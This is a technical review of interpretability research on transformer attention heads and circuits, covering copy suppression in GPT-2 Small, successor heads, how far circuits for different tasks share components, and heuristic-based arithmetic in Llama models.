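Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence in all its predictions. Some attention heads lower its confidence in particular words. Researchers first found these heads in narrow tasks, where they seemed to push the model towards the wrong answer. Examples include the IOI circuit's two negative name movers and the prefix-matching heads that Olsson and colleagues found working against induction. Training should weaken a head that only makes predictions worse, so these heads were probably useful somewhere else. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out where by studying one of the negative name movers on ordinary web text.

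### How copy suppression works

The head is L10H7, meaning head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", three things happen at the last word:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", since a word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again.
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love". Its query comes from the residual stream, which by now contains the prediction.
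3. Its OV part lowers the logit for "love".

The correct word, "war", becomes more probable as a result, although the head does nothing to promote it. In an example from web text, the head stops the model from writing "Adobe Adobe" where the text has "Adobe passwords".

Copy suppression looks harmful on IOI prompts because the right answer is always a word copied from earlier in the sentence. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 makes "Mary" less likely.

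McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model was predicting partway through. They sampled from the 5% of tokens where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: an earlier word was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two words the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

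### Evidence from the weights

Examples can mislead, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights on GPT-2 Small's entire vocabulary. They represented each token by the output of the first MLP, which they write as MLP₀(W_E). For the OV part, they computed:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

Each column of this matrix gives the head's effect on every logit when it attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of about 50,000 in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The weights also predicted the head's behaviour on real text fairly well. In 78% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most.

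For the QK part, they built a query that contained only the prediction of one token and compared it with a key for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token got the highest attention score for 95.7% of tokens. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a prediction. This comparison matters because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the first result could also have come from a head that attends to copies of the current token.

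These tests use cleaner vectors than the head receives in practice. On real text, keeping only the part of the keys that matched this simple representation reduced attention to the important tokens by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The head must therefore also use other information in the full vectors.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, to see how much of its effect remained. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They measured the result with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

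effect explained = 1 − D_CS / D_MA

D_MA is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the head's direct effect is replaced by its average. D_CS is the same quantity when only copy suppression remains. If D_MA were 0.100 and D_CS were 0.0231, copy suppression would explain 76.9% of the head's effect. That percentage is the paper's result, but the two divergences are invented for illustration.

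| What the researchers restricted | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| What the head writes | 81.1% |
| Which tokens it can write about | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Attention, recomputed only from the model's predictions | 25% |
| The same, also counting related words and fitting two numbers per vocabulary token | 61% |

The last two rows come from a stricter test, which shows that the paper explains what the head writes better than how strongly it attends. The test that produced the 76.9% figure uses the head's real attention weights and only limits which tokens they can apply to. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when or how much the head will suppress a copy.

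The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. The share also depends on the metric. It was 82% when measured by the head's net effect on loss, but 45% when measured by the absolute size of each change in loss. L10H7 made predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improved, and copy suppression describes its large effects better than its small ones. All these figures are shares of one head's direct effect, not of the model's behaviour.

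Copy suppression also extends to related words. When L10H7 attends to "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" more than "prisons" itself.

### Why removing a head can look like repair

Copy suppression helps explain why the IOI circuit survives the loss of all three name movers. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to the logit gap between "Mary" and "John", both before and after they ablated the name movers. If head c contributed x_c before and y_c after, its share of the self-repair is:

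(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

A head that contributed −2 before and −0.5 after would add 1.5 to the repair, even though it still works against the right answer. By this measure, L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, accounted for 39% of self-repair.

With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. They therefore suppress it less, without detecting any damage. To check this, the researchers replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about other names. L10H7 had attended to "Mary" much more than to the first "John", but the difference fell to 0.08. For L11H10, it fell almost to zero.

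Backup heads supply much of the remaining repair. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so after the ablation they attend to it more and copy it themselves. It is unclear what controls them. Removing the predicted name from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, although the researchers had expected that name to be the controlling signal. The 39% figure comes from one task in one small model, so copy suppression may account for a very different share of self-repair in other tasks or models.

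### Tests on other prompts and models

If copy suppression is general, the same heads should suppress copies in tasks that don't involve names. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with a strong negative effect in IOI also tended to lower the correct token in repeated random sequences, and L10H7 ranked highest on both. The negative name movers and at least some of Olsson and colleagues' odd induction heads therefore seem to be examples of one mechanism. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

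In separate work, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the heads on false statements, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small usually answers "Google". Multiplying the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. This could mean that the heads suppress false statements, or only that they suppress copying.

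Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished between the two explanations by making the first statement true, so that the correct answer was also a copy. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But strengthening them fivefold reduced GPT-2's share of correct answers to below 90%, and strengthening them tenfold reduced it to below 70%. This supports copy suppression, and it is a better test than another IOI experiment would be because the original paper did not use these prompts.

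*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), another reproduction, raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 Small from 5% to 46% with the same fivefold increase. But true answers outnumbered false ones only in a few subject areas, mainly cars and computers, where a product's name often contains its maker's, as in "Honda Aviator". Once the heads suppressed the false copy, the model could copy the true answer from the product's name, so the heads probably weren't helping it recall facts.

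Dotsinski's team did not find a similarly small group of influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening two heads that favoured true answers, or switching off one that favoured false answers, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Larger models may distribute the mechanism across more heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found two heads that supported the false answer for some kinds of question and the true one for others. The mechanism may be general, but these results give little reason to expect every large model to have one head that performs it as consistently as L10H7.

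*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a related mechanism in small models that sort lists. A suppressing head makes small corrections to the output of a copying head. The two heads work in parallel, so neither can respond to the other's output, whereas the head described in *Copy Suppression* reacts to an earlier prediction.

### Copying develops before suppression

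McDougall and colleagues suggested three reasons why negative heads form. The heads may reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier heads, or cancel a side effect of using one matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have negative heads. The researchers proposed testing the second reason by checking when the copying and its correction each appear in training.

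In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models pass through a phase early in training of preferring the repeated name, "John", on the IOI task. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 32% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was steadily falling. Nine other training runs of models this size had the same dip.

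At that point, several heads were already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name these heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name put less than 1% of its attention on that name's second mention, but 85% a thousand steps later. Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The average logit gap went from −0.75, which favours the wrong name, to +0.85. In models of three sizes, this change closed between 35% and 68% of the distance to the fully trained model.

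Copying appears before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct naive copying. But the heads in this study suppress the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers suppress the right one, so this is not a direct replication. Dahiya and Blondin do not establish why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

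### Successor heads

Successor heads also emerged from simple tasks, such as continuing a list of days or numbers. Gould and colleagues found that a short path through the model is enough to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". For a token t, the path produces these logits:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

The embedding and the first MLP turn "Monday" into an internal representation. The head's OV part then converts this into a vector that the unembedding maps to "Tuesday". This conversion is the essential step, since fewer than 1% of predictions were the next item when Gould and colleagues read them directly from the first MLP's output. More often, the predictions completed a common phrase, such as "first time" or "Sunday morning".

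The researchers looked for such heads using eight kinds of sequence, including numerals up to 200, number words, months and letters. A head passes on a token if it raises the next item's logit more than that of any other item in the same sequence. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and a score above one half makes it a successor head. The test is fairly lenient, since a head could pass on "Monday" while raising the logit of an unrelated word more than that of "Tuesday".

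Not every model has a successor head. GPT-2 Large has none, although both smaller and larger models do. In Pythia-1.4B, which does have one, the best head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next best.

### The mod-10 features

A head that can increment both "2" and "February" needs some way to detect that both are second in their sequence. Gould and colleagues looked for this mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few features from a long learned list. They found ten features, f₀ to f₉, that correspond to the last digit of an item's position. For example, f₂ is present in "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February".

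Other methods gave similar results. A probe trained only on numerals to identify the last digit was right for 94 of 102 other items, such as number words and months. Some neurons in the first MLP responded most strongly at every tenth number.

If the head really uses these features, changing them should change its output. Take the representation of "fifth", subtract f₅ and add f₇:

MLP₀("fifth") − k · f₅ + k · f₇

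Here k sets the strength of the change. The head's output now favours "eighth", the successor of "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours larger numbers over smaller ones for reasons that the mod-10 features don't capture. Editing the features also failed to steer days or letters. A last digit is an awkward code outside ordinary numbers. For example, January (1) and November (11) share the last digit 1, and f₁ behaves like November.

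The researchers also tested the broader idea that the model stores an item's position separately from its type of sequence, so that "February" is roughly "second" plus "month". They learned a way to split the representations into these two parts, then combined the position from one item with the type from another to produce a third. This worked on every held-out pair and on most Roman numerals, which they had not used in training. But when they passed the recombined Roman numerals through the successor head, it gave the right next item only 12.5% of the time. The model seems to represent position separately, but this split doesn't fully match the information the head uses.

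### The other jobs of a successor head

Gould and colleagues next studied L12H0 on 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. Incrementing accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss, more than any other behaviour they identified. With a different ablation method, incrementing accounted for 33%, acronyms and copying for 11% each, and predicting an item further along a sequence than the next one for 10%. About a third of the reduction fitted none of these categories.

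Acronyms are the most surprising of these tasks. The head might attend to "Defense" and help predict "OSD", whose last letter comes from that word. Testing the head only on days and numbers would never have revealed this. The head is still very important for incrementing, and in all 64 numbered-list examples it contributed more to the right answer than any other head. So a head can be the main component for one task even though that task accounts for well under half of what the head contributes on ordinary text.

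Successor heads are therefore weaker evidence than L10H7 that a general part does the same job wherever it works. The name can also come to cover heads that do something else. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) calls heads "successor-like" if they attend from a character to the separator just before it, without assuming that they increment anything.

### From a narrow clue to a general role

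Researchers learned from the IOI study which of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to examine, but the study couldn't have established what L10H7 does. Every right answer in the IOI task is a name copied from the prompt, so a head that suppresses copying looks the same as one that favours wrong answers. Researchers can only tell them apart using text where copying is sometimes a mistake. Similarly, researchers found successor heads through sequence tasks, but needed ordinary text to see how much else those heads do.

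Understanding L10H7 made it possible to explain the negative name movers, link them to heads that work against induction, account for part of self-repair, and predict the effect of strengthening the same heads on true statements. Supporters of general mechanisms hope that understanding one mechanism will help explain several behaviours in this way.

Copy suppression and successor heads are well known because they turned out to be general. A head that matters in only one narrow task is unlikely to become the subject of a paper, so we can't use these two examples to estimate how often a narrow study leads to a general mechanism. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to choose a set of published circuits in advance and test every head in them on ordinary text.

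*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a newer candidate, a set of three "countdown heads" in one layer whose combined output grows as a sentence approaches the length the prompt asked for. This growth doesn't prove that the heads cause the sentence to end, and they could do other things on ordinary text, as successor heads do.

Researchers can also search for general heads without starting from a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks all 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B by a statistic computed on web text. The model's strongest induction head came third, and three other induction heads were in the top fifteen. The remaining heads could not be checked against an independent account, because nobody has compiled a catalogue of circuits for Gemma. Narrow studies are therefore still needed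 to test whether a broad survey has identified heads correctly.

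## How far circuits for different tasks share components

Copy suppression and successor heads show that a single attention head can serve many tasks. Researchers have also found plenty of overlap between whole circuits for different tasks, but its meaning is less clear.

### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The model reads that a table holds objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then has to give the colour of one of them, such as the pencil. One worked example comes before each question. GPT-2 Small does badly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has its own version of the IOI circuit.

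They traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a component's effect along one chosen route, such as directly on the logits or through the queries of certain later heads. They worked backwards from the output and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
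| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads notice the repeated name | Largely the same heads notice the repeated object |
| Guide the mover heads | Three inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Three content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover lowers the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |

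Of the seven heads that differ, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only in IOI, and the three content gatherers matter only in Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads from those layers had no effect.

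GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads could have helped by ruling out the wrong colours, as they rule out the wrong name in IOI. They were active, but they attended to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token, as an inactive head does when it uses that token as an attention sink.

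Merullo and colleagues then made these four heads attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to make the change, and a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will help if it is pointed at the wrong colours. The mover heads' response is better evidence, since they attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the inhibition heads and mover heads interact similarly in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use this interaction for Colored Objects without the intervention.

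The overlap is also far greater than chance. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and two random sets as large as these circuits would share about two. But exceeding chance is weak evidence if some heads matter in nearly every task. To show that circuits don't always overlap, Merullo and colleagues pointed to the greater-than circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, for a task in which a model must complete a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. In GPT-2 Small, this circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit. The contrast is useful, but Merullo and colleagues only briefly compared two published circuits in a smaller model and did not repeat their own experiment on the greater-than task.

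Other overlaps involve more obviously related tasks. In 2024, Michael Lan, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez found that several sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared subcircuit. Li and Subramani accept such findings but question how they are usually interpreted. Two tasks might share a component because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that component for everything. Comparing only related tasks can't distinguish between these explanations.

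### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani therefore chose six tasks, most of which have little in common: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find the circuits and 200 others to test them.

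Patching every component separately would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects with two methods. The main one, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores a component c like this:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · average gradient at c

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is an altered prompt with a different answer, and a_c is the component's activation. The gradient, averaged over several points between the two prompts, measures how sensitive the correct answer's log-probability is to that activation. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a signal passed back through the model under different rules.

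For each example i, the 10% of components with the highest scores form a circuit C_i. The task circuit S_P contains every component that appears in at least a share P of these individual circuits. Consistency is then:

Reuse@P = average over examples of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

With P set at 50%, if 62 of the 70 components in an example's circuit belong to the task circuit, its reuse is 89%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and recorded the fall in accuracy on every task. The specificity gap for task A is:

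gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits)

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 on average. The gap is only one point, so the addition circuit matters for addition, but barely more than the other circuits do.

They also calculated how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated the same number and type of components at random. The last column gives this difference as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

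| Components and method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap | Extra loss compared with random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Neurons make a circuit more specific, but few of them recur across examples. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zero.

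The gap of 0.7 points may understate how specific the larger components are. If every circuit contains some parts that the model can't work without, ablating any circuit will ruin every task, and ablating a task's own circuit can't do much more damage. Li and Subramani partly dealt with this problem by separately ablating the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, removing these exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. So most of these circuits lack task-specific components, but a model can have a fairly specific set for some tasks.

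Although few neurons are reused, even 3.9% shows consistency between examples. If each example used a random 10% of the neurons, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. The model could also be using the same method each time even though the neurons vary. For example, it could apply the same steps to "Mary" and "Frodo" but need different neurons to represent the two names.

Li and Subramani found signs of this when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top features for each individual example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that those that select the name vary between examples.

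In this experiment, such features mostly behaved like neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would make circuits both consistent and specific. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with addition accounting for most of the difference. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study. But the result is preliminary and comes from one model, and all six tasks required only short answers.

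### Why overlap proves little by itself

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits each contain a random share p of the model, the expected value is about:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two random 10% subsets have an expected intersection over union of 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05. The average between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was 0.56, more than ten times as high. This overlap alone does not show that the tasks share an algorithm.

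However, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Much of the 0.56 must therefore come from the kinds of component that EAP-IG tends to select, whatever the task.

The composition of the circuits suggests how this happens. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, but its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. A typical task circuit has about 23 components. Two sets of 23 blocks chosen at random from the 26 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.79 on average, and the counts that Li and Subramani report for the two Gemma models imply an average of about 0.8. In these models, the overlap between tasks is no greater than we would expect given that the method selects mostly MLP blocks.

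The same explanation doesn't fully account for the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B. A typical circuit in that model has about 38 of the 672 heads and 20 of the 28 MLP blocks. Random circuits with this composition would overlap by about 0.16, but the actual overlap is about 0.35, so some components matter across tasks more often than chance predicts. Even so, two tasks could use the same MLP block for unrelated purposes, because a block contains thousands of neurons. When measured by neurons, the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks except the two ARC tasks.

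These calculations don't undermine the figure of 25 out of 32 heads. Merullo and colleagues included only attention heads in their circuits, so a preference for MLP blocks can't have inflated the figure.

Consistency within a task can also mislead, because the same components can recur across examples of a task that the model cannot do. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with saved copies from its training, and counted components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse by this stricter measure was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and mostly stayed below 26% for the rest of the main training stage. At the end of that stage, the model still got only about 2% of addition problems right.

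Li and Subramani also found that the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. We would expect random circuits of the composition above to share about four MLP blocks and no heads. One of the three heads is an attention sink, which puts 76% of its attention on the token that begins every text. Another divides its attention between that token and the prompt, and attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

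The last head, L15H18, attends to different but relevant things in each task. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the "true" and "false" values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. This might be one general operation, such as fetching the items that the task is about. But the measurements cover only where the head attends, not what it writes, and the 14 MLP blocks were not studied.

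### Shared early layers and specialised later heads

Three papers from 2026 support the view that circuits for different tasks partly overlap. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small, including IOI, Colored Objects, two versions of greater-than and three tests of grammar. They wanted a method that didn't require a matching altered prompt for every example, since the choice of alteration can change which circuit is found.

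For each task, they wrote 100 examples and five paraphrases of each. They calculated how changing the model's weights would affect its loss on the task and averaged these gradients over each example's paraphrases. They used singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to find what the gradients for different examples had in common. A head ranks highly if its weights contribute a lot to these directions and the gradients in its layer are consistent across examples.

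This allows a more informative comparison than checking whether a head appears on two lists. Let U_s and U_t contain the main gradient directions for a head on tasks s and t, and let r_s and r_t be the numbers of directions. The overlap is then:

overlap = ‖U_sᵀ U_t‖² / min(r_s, r_t)

The score equals 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Two tasks that use the same head for unrelated jobs should get a low score.

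Zhang and colleagues classified nine heads in the first three layers as universal. As a causal test, they restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with these heads, which increased the logit gap in favour of the right answer by 0.86 to 4.51 on all 12 tasks. Zhang and colleagues associate the universal heads with induction and early processing of position, but an ordinary induction head can't be in the first layer. They could classify almost no heads in the next four layers. In the last five, they found heads that seemed to serve one task or one family of tasks. Six of the seven components they classified as specific to IOI belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

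The labels for later heads depend on which tasks are in the comparison. One of the two main heads in the greater-than family is L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a general copy suppressor. Greater-than prompts may bring out this function because the model must avoid repeating the digits of the first year, though nobody has tested this explanation here. The pair also affects tasks outside this family. The same test increased the logit gap on the two greater-than tasks by 0.32 and 0.40 but reduced it on IOI by 0.50, as we would expect from a negative name mover. A head can therefore look specialised because only a few of the chosen tasks benefit from its general function.

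The results also fit poorly with the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects. Zhang and colleagues grouped most of their tasks into families, but neither of these two joined one. They classified two of the name movers as specific to IOI, whereas in GPT-2 Medium the mover heads were among the clearest cases of sharing. One possible reason is that GPT-2 Small is bad at Colored Objects, so its gradients may not reveal a working circuit. The overlap may also be particular to GPT-2 Medium or to path patching. Running both methods on the same model would help explain the difference.

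Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found a shared pattern with different parts in a very different setting. They compared base models with versions that had received further training to follow instructions. Their tasks were six formatting instructions, such as writing entirely in capitals, avoiding commas or adding a title. Weight patching copies the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model and leaves the prompt unchanged. To score each change, they measured how closely a middle-layer vector matched the direction associated with following the instruction:

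score = (match after patching − match in base model) / (match in trained model − match in base model)

A score of 1 means the copied weights closed the whole gap between the models. Activation patching can highlight a head that only passes on a signal from elsewhere, so copying weights is a better way to find the parts where training produced the signal.

In all six tasks Sun and colleagues studied, neurons in early layers seemed to create the signal, attention heads in the middle gathered it, and later neurons turned it into output. But the most important heads and neurons for different instructions overlapped little. When they restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one task, that task usually improved the most, and the others improved somewhat.

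The shared pattern may reflect how transformers work more than how they follow instructions. Only attention can move information from an instruction to the position where the model writes its answer, so any such task needs attention heads somewhere in the middle. The study also left out other instructions because no strong enough direction was found for them, which may have made the remaining tasks look more alike.

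The third paper, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026), concerns contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat words from its prompt even when they don't answer the question. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", "Tokyo" becomes more likely. Niu and colleagues had earlier found attention heads that contribute to this and argued that they were largely specific to each kind of relation. Zheng and Shi tested that claim in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 relations from four families, such as part-whole relations.

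They searched for the 80 heads whose removal best reduced the problem for each relation, then tried each set on the other relations. If M is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one, recovery is:

R = (M after ablation − M with distraction) / (M without distraction − M with distraction)

If the distraction reduces the gap from 5 to 2 and ablation raises it back to 5, recovery is 1. A value above 1 means that ablation raised the gap above its original level.

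Among the sets of heads that Zheng and Shi found for single relations, those found for the relation being tested worked best. Their average recovery was 1.404, which was 0.512 above the average set. Sets for other relations in the same family scored 0.069 above that average, and sets from other families scored 0.054 below it, which implies that even heads from an unrelated family had a recovery of about 0.84. A set found by searching on all the relations together did slightly better than the relation-specific sets, at 1.464. The heads are therefore much less specific than the earlier work suggested, although the exact relation still matters.

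It is less clear that the shared heads form a single mechanism. When Zheng and Shi excluded the general set's 80 heads and took the next best 80 for each family, recovery was still 0.959, so two sets with no heads in common can have a similar effect. The scores above 1 also suggest that removing so many heads changes more than the response to the distraction.

### Shared algorithm or shared infrastructure

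If the overlap reflects a shared algorithm, a shared component performs one step that both tasks need, such as copying an item from a list of options. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise to new situations.

If the overlap reflects shared infrastructure, the component does work that the model needs but that has little to do with either task, such as assembling words from tokens or providing an attention sink.

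Ablating the shared components on a third task that doesn't need the proposed step would help to show whether they perform that step or serve as general infrastructure. Removing a copying mechanism should do little damage to a task with nothing to copy, while removing infrastructure should damage almost every task. The shared core that Li and Subramani ablated behaved like infrastructure, since removing it harmed most tasks. The published comparison with the greater-than task suggests that the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium perform a specific step, but it doesn't include an ablation.

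Patching between tasks would be a more demanding test. If a component passes on the same kind of information in two tasks, patching its output from one into the other should change the answer in a way researchers can predict. Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags passed a test like this, because tags from sentences about fruit still linked people to the right countries. The experiment with four heads in Colored Objects is weaker evidence because the researchers set the attention patterns by hand, although they correctly predicted how the mover heads would respond.

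On current evidence, most of the overlap between circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks looks like infrastructure or a side effect of the method, while the overlap in mover heads is more likely to reflect a common copying step. Either explanation could still apply to L15H18. A researcher could test this by replacing the head's output on one addition problem with its output on another. If the head supplies the digits, the answer should shift towards the other problem's sum, and the equivalent replacement in IOI should shift the answer towards another name. If both answers only became less accurate, that would suggest that the model depends on the head but does not use it to fetch the items in the question.

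## Arithmetic: many heuristics or one shared addition module

Researchers have tested addition thoroughly by patching between tasks. Arithmetic is also where the disagreement about general-purpose mechanisms is sharpest, because two papers describe nearly the same model in very different terms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a large collection of simple, unrelated rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds that its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the same small group of neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

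### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues gave models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operators. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and patched in activations from other prompts to find the components that affected the answer.

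Three attention heads serve all four operators. At the equals sign, one fetches the first number, one the operator and one the second number. MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. To calculate this, the researchers divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. If r is this ratio, then:

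faithfulness = (r_circuit − r_none) / (1 − r_none)

Here r_none is the ratio when every component has its average output. This measure is less demanding than accuracy, because a circuit can score close to 1 while ranking a wrong answer slightly above the correct one. The circuit also included every MLP in full, so the score of 0.96 mainly shows that few attention heads matter.

From layer 16 onwards, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and found regular patterns. Some neurons respond when a number or the result falls within a range. Others respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits, and a few respond when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to the result usually raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, while many that respond to only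 one of the numbers pass information to later layers.

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The table combines this rule with two others of the kinds the researchers found, using invented sizes for the logit boosts.

| Rule | 158 | 148 | 168 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
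| Result ends in 8 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but together they put 158 two logits ahead of 168, which makes it about seven times as probable.

The researchers matched neurons to rules automatically. If k prompts fit a rule, they took the k prompts on which the neuron had the strongest effect and counted a match if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. That share depends on the 60% threshold, which the researchers chose after estimating the number of false matches by hand, and on the list of several hundred candidate rules.

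Two ablation tests support the idea that many rules contribute to each answer. In the first, removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In the second, removing neurons from several rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied brought accuracy close to zero.

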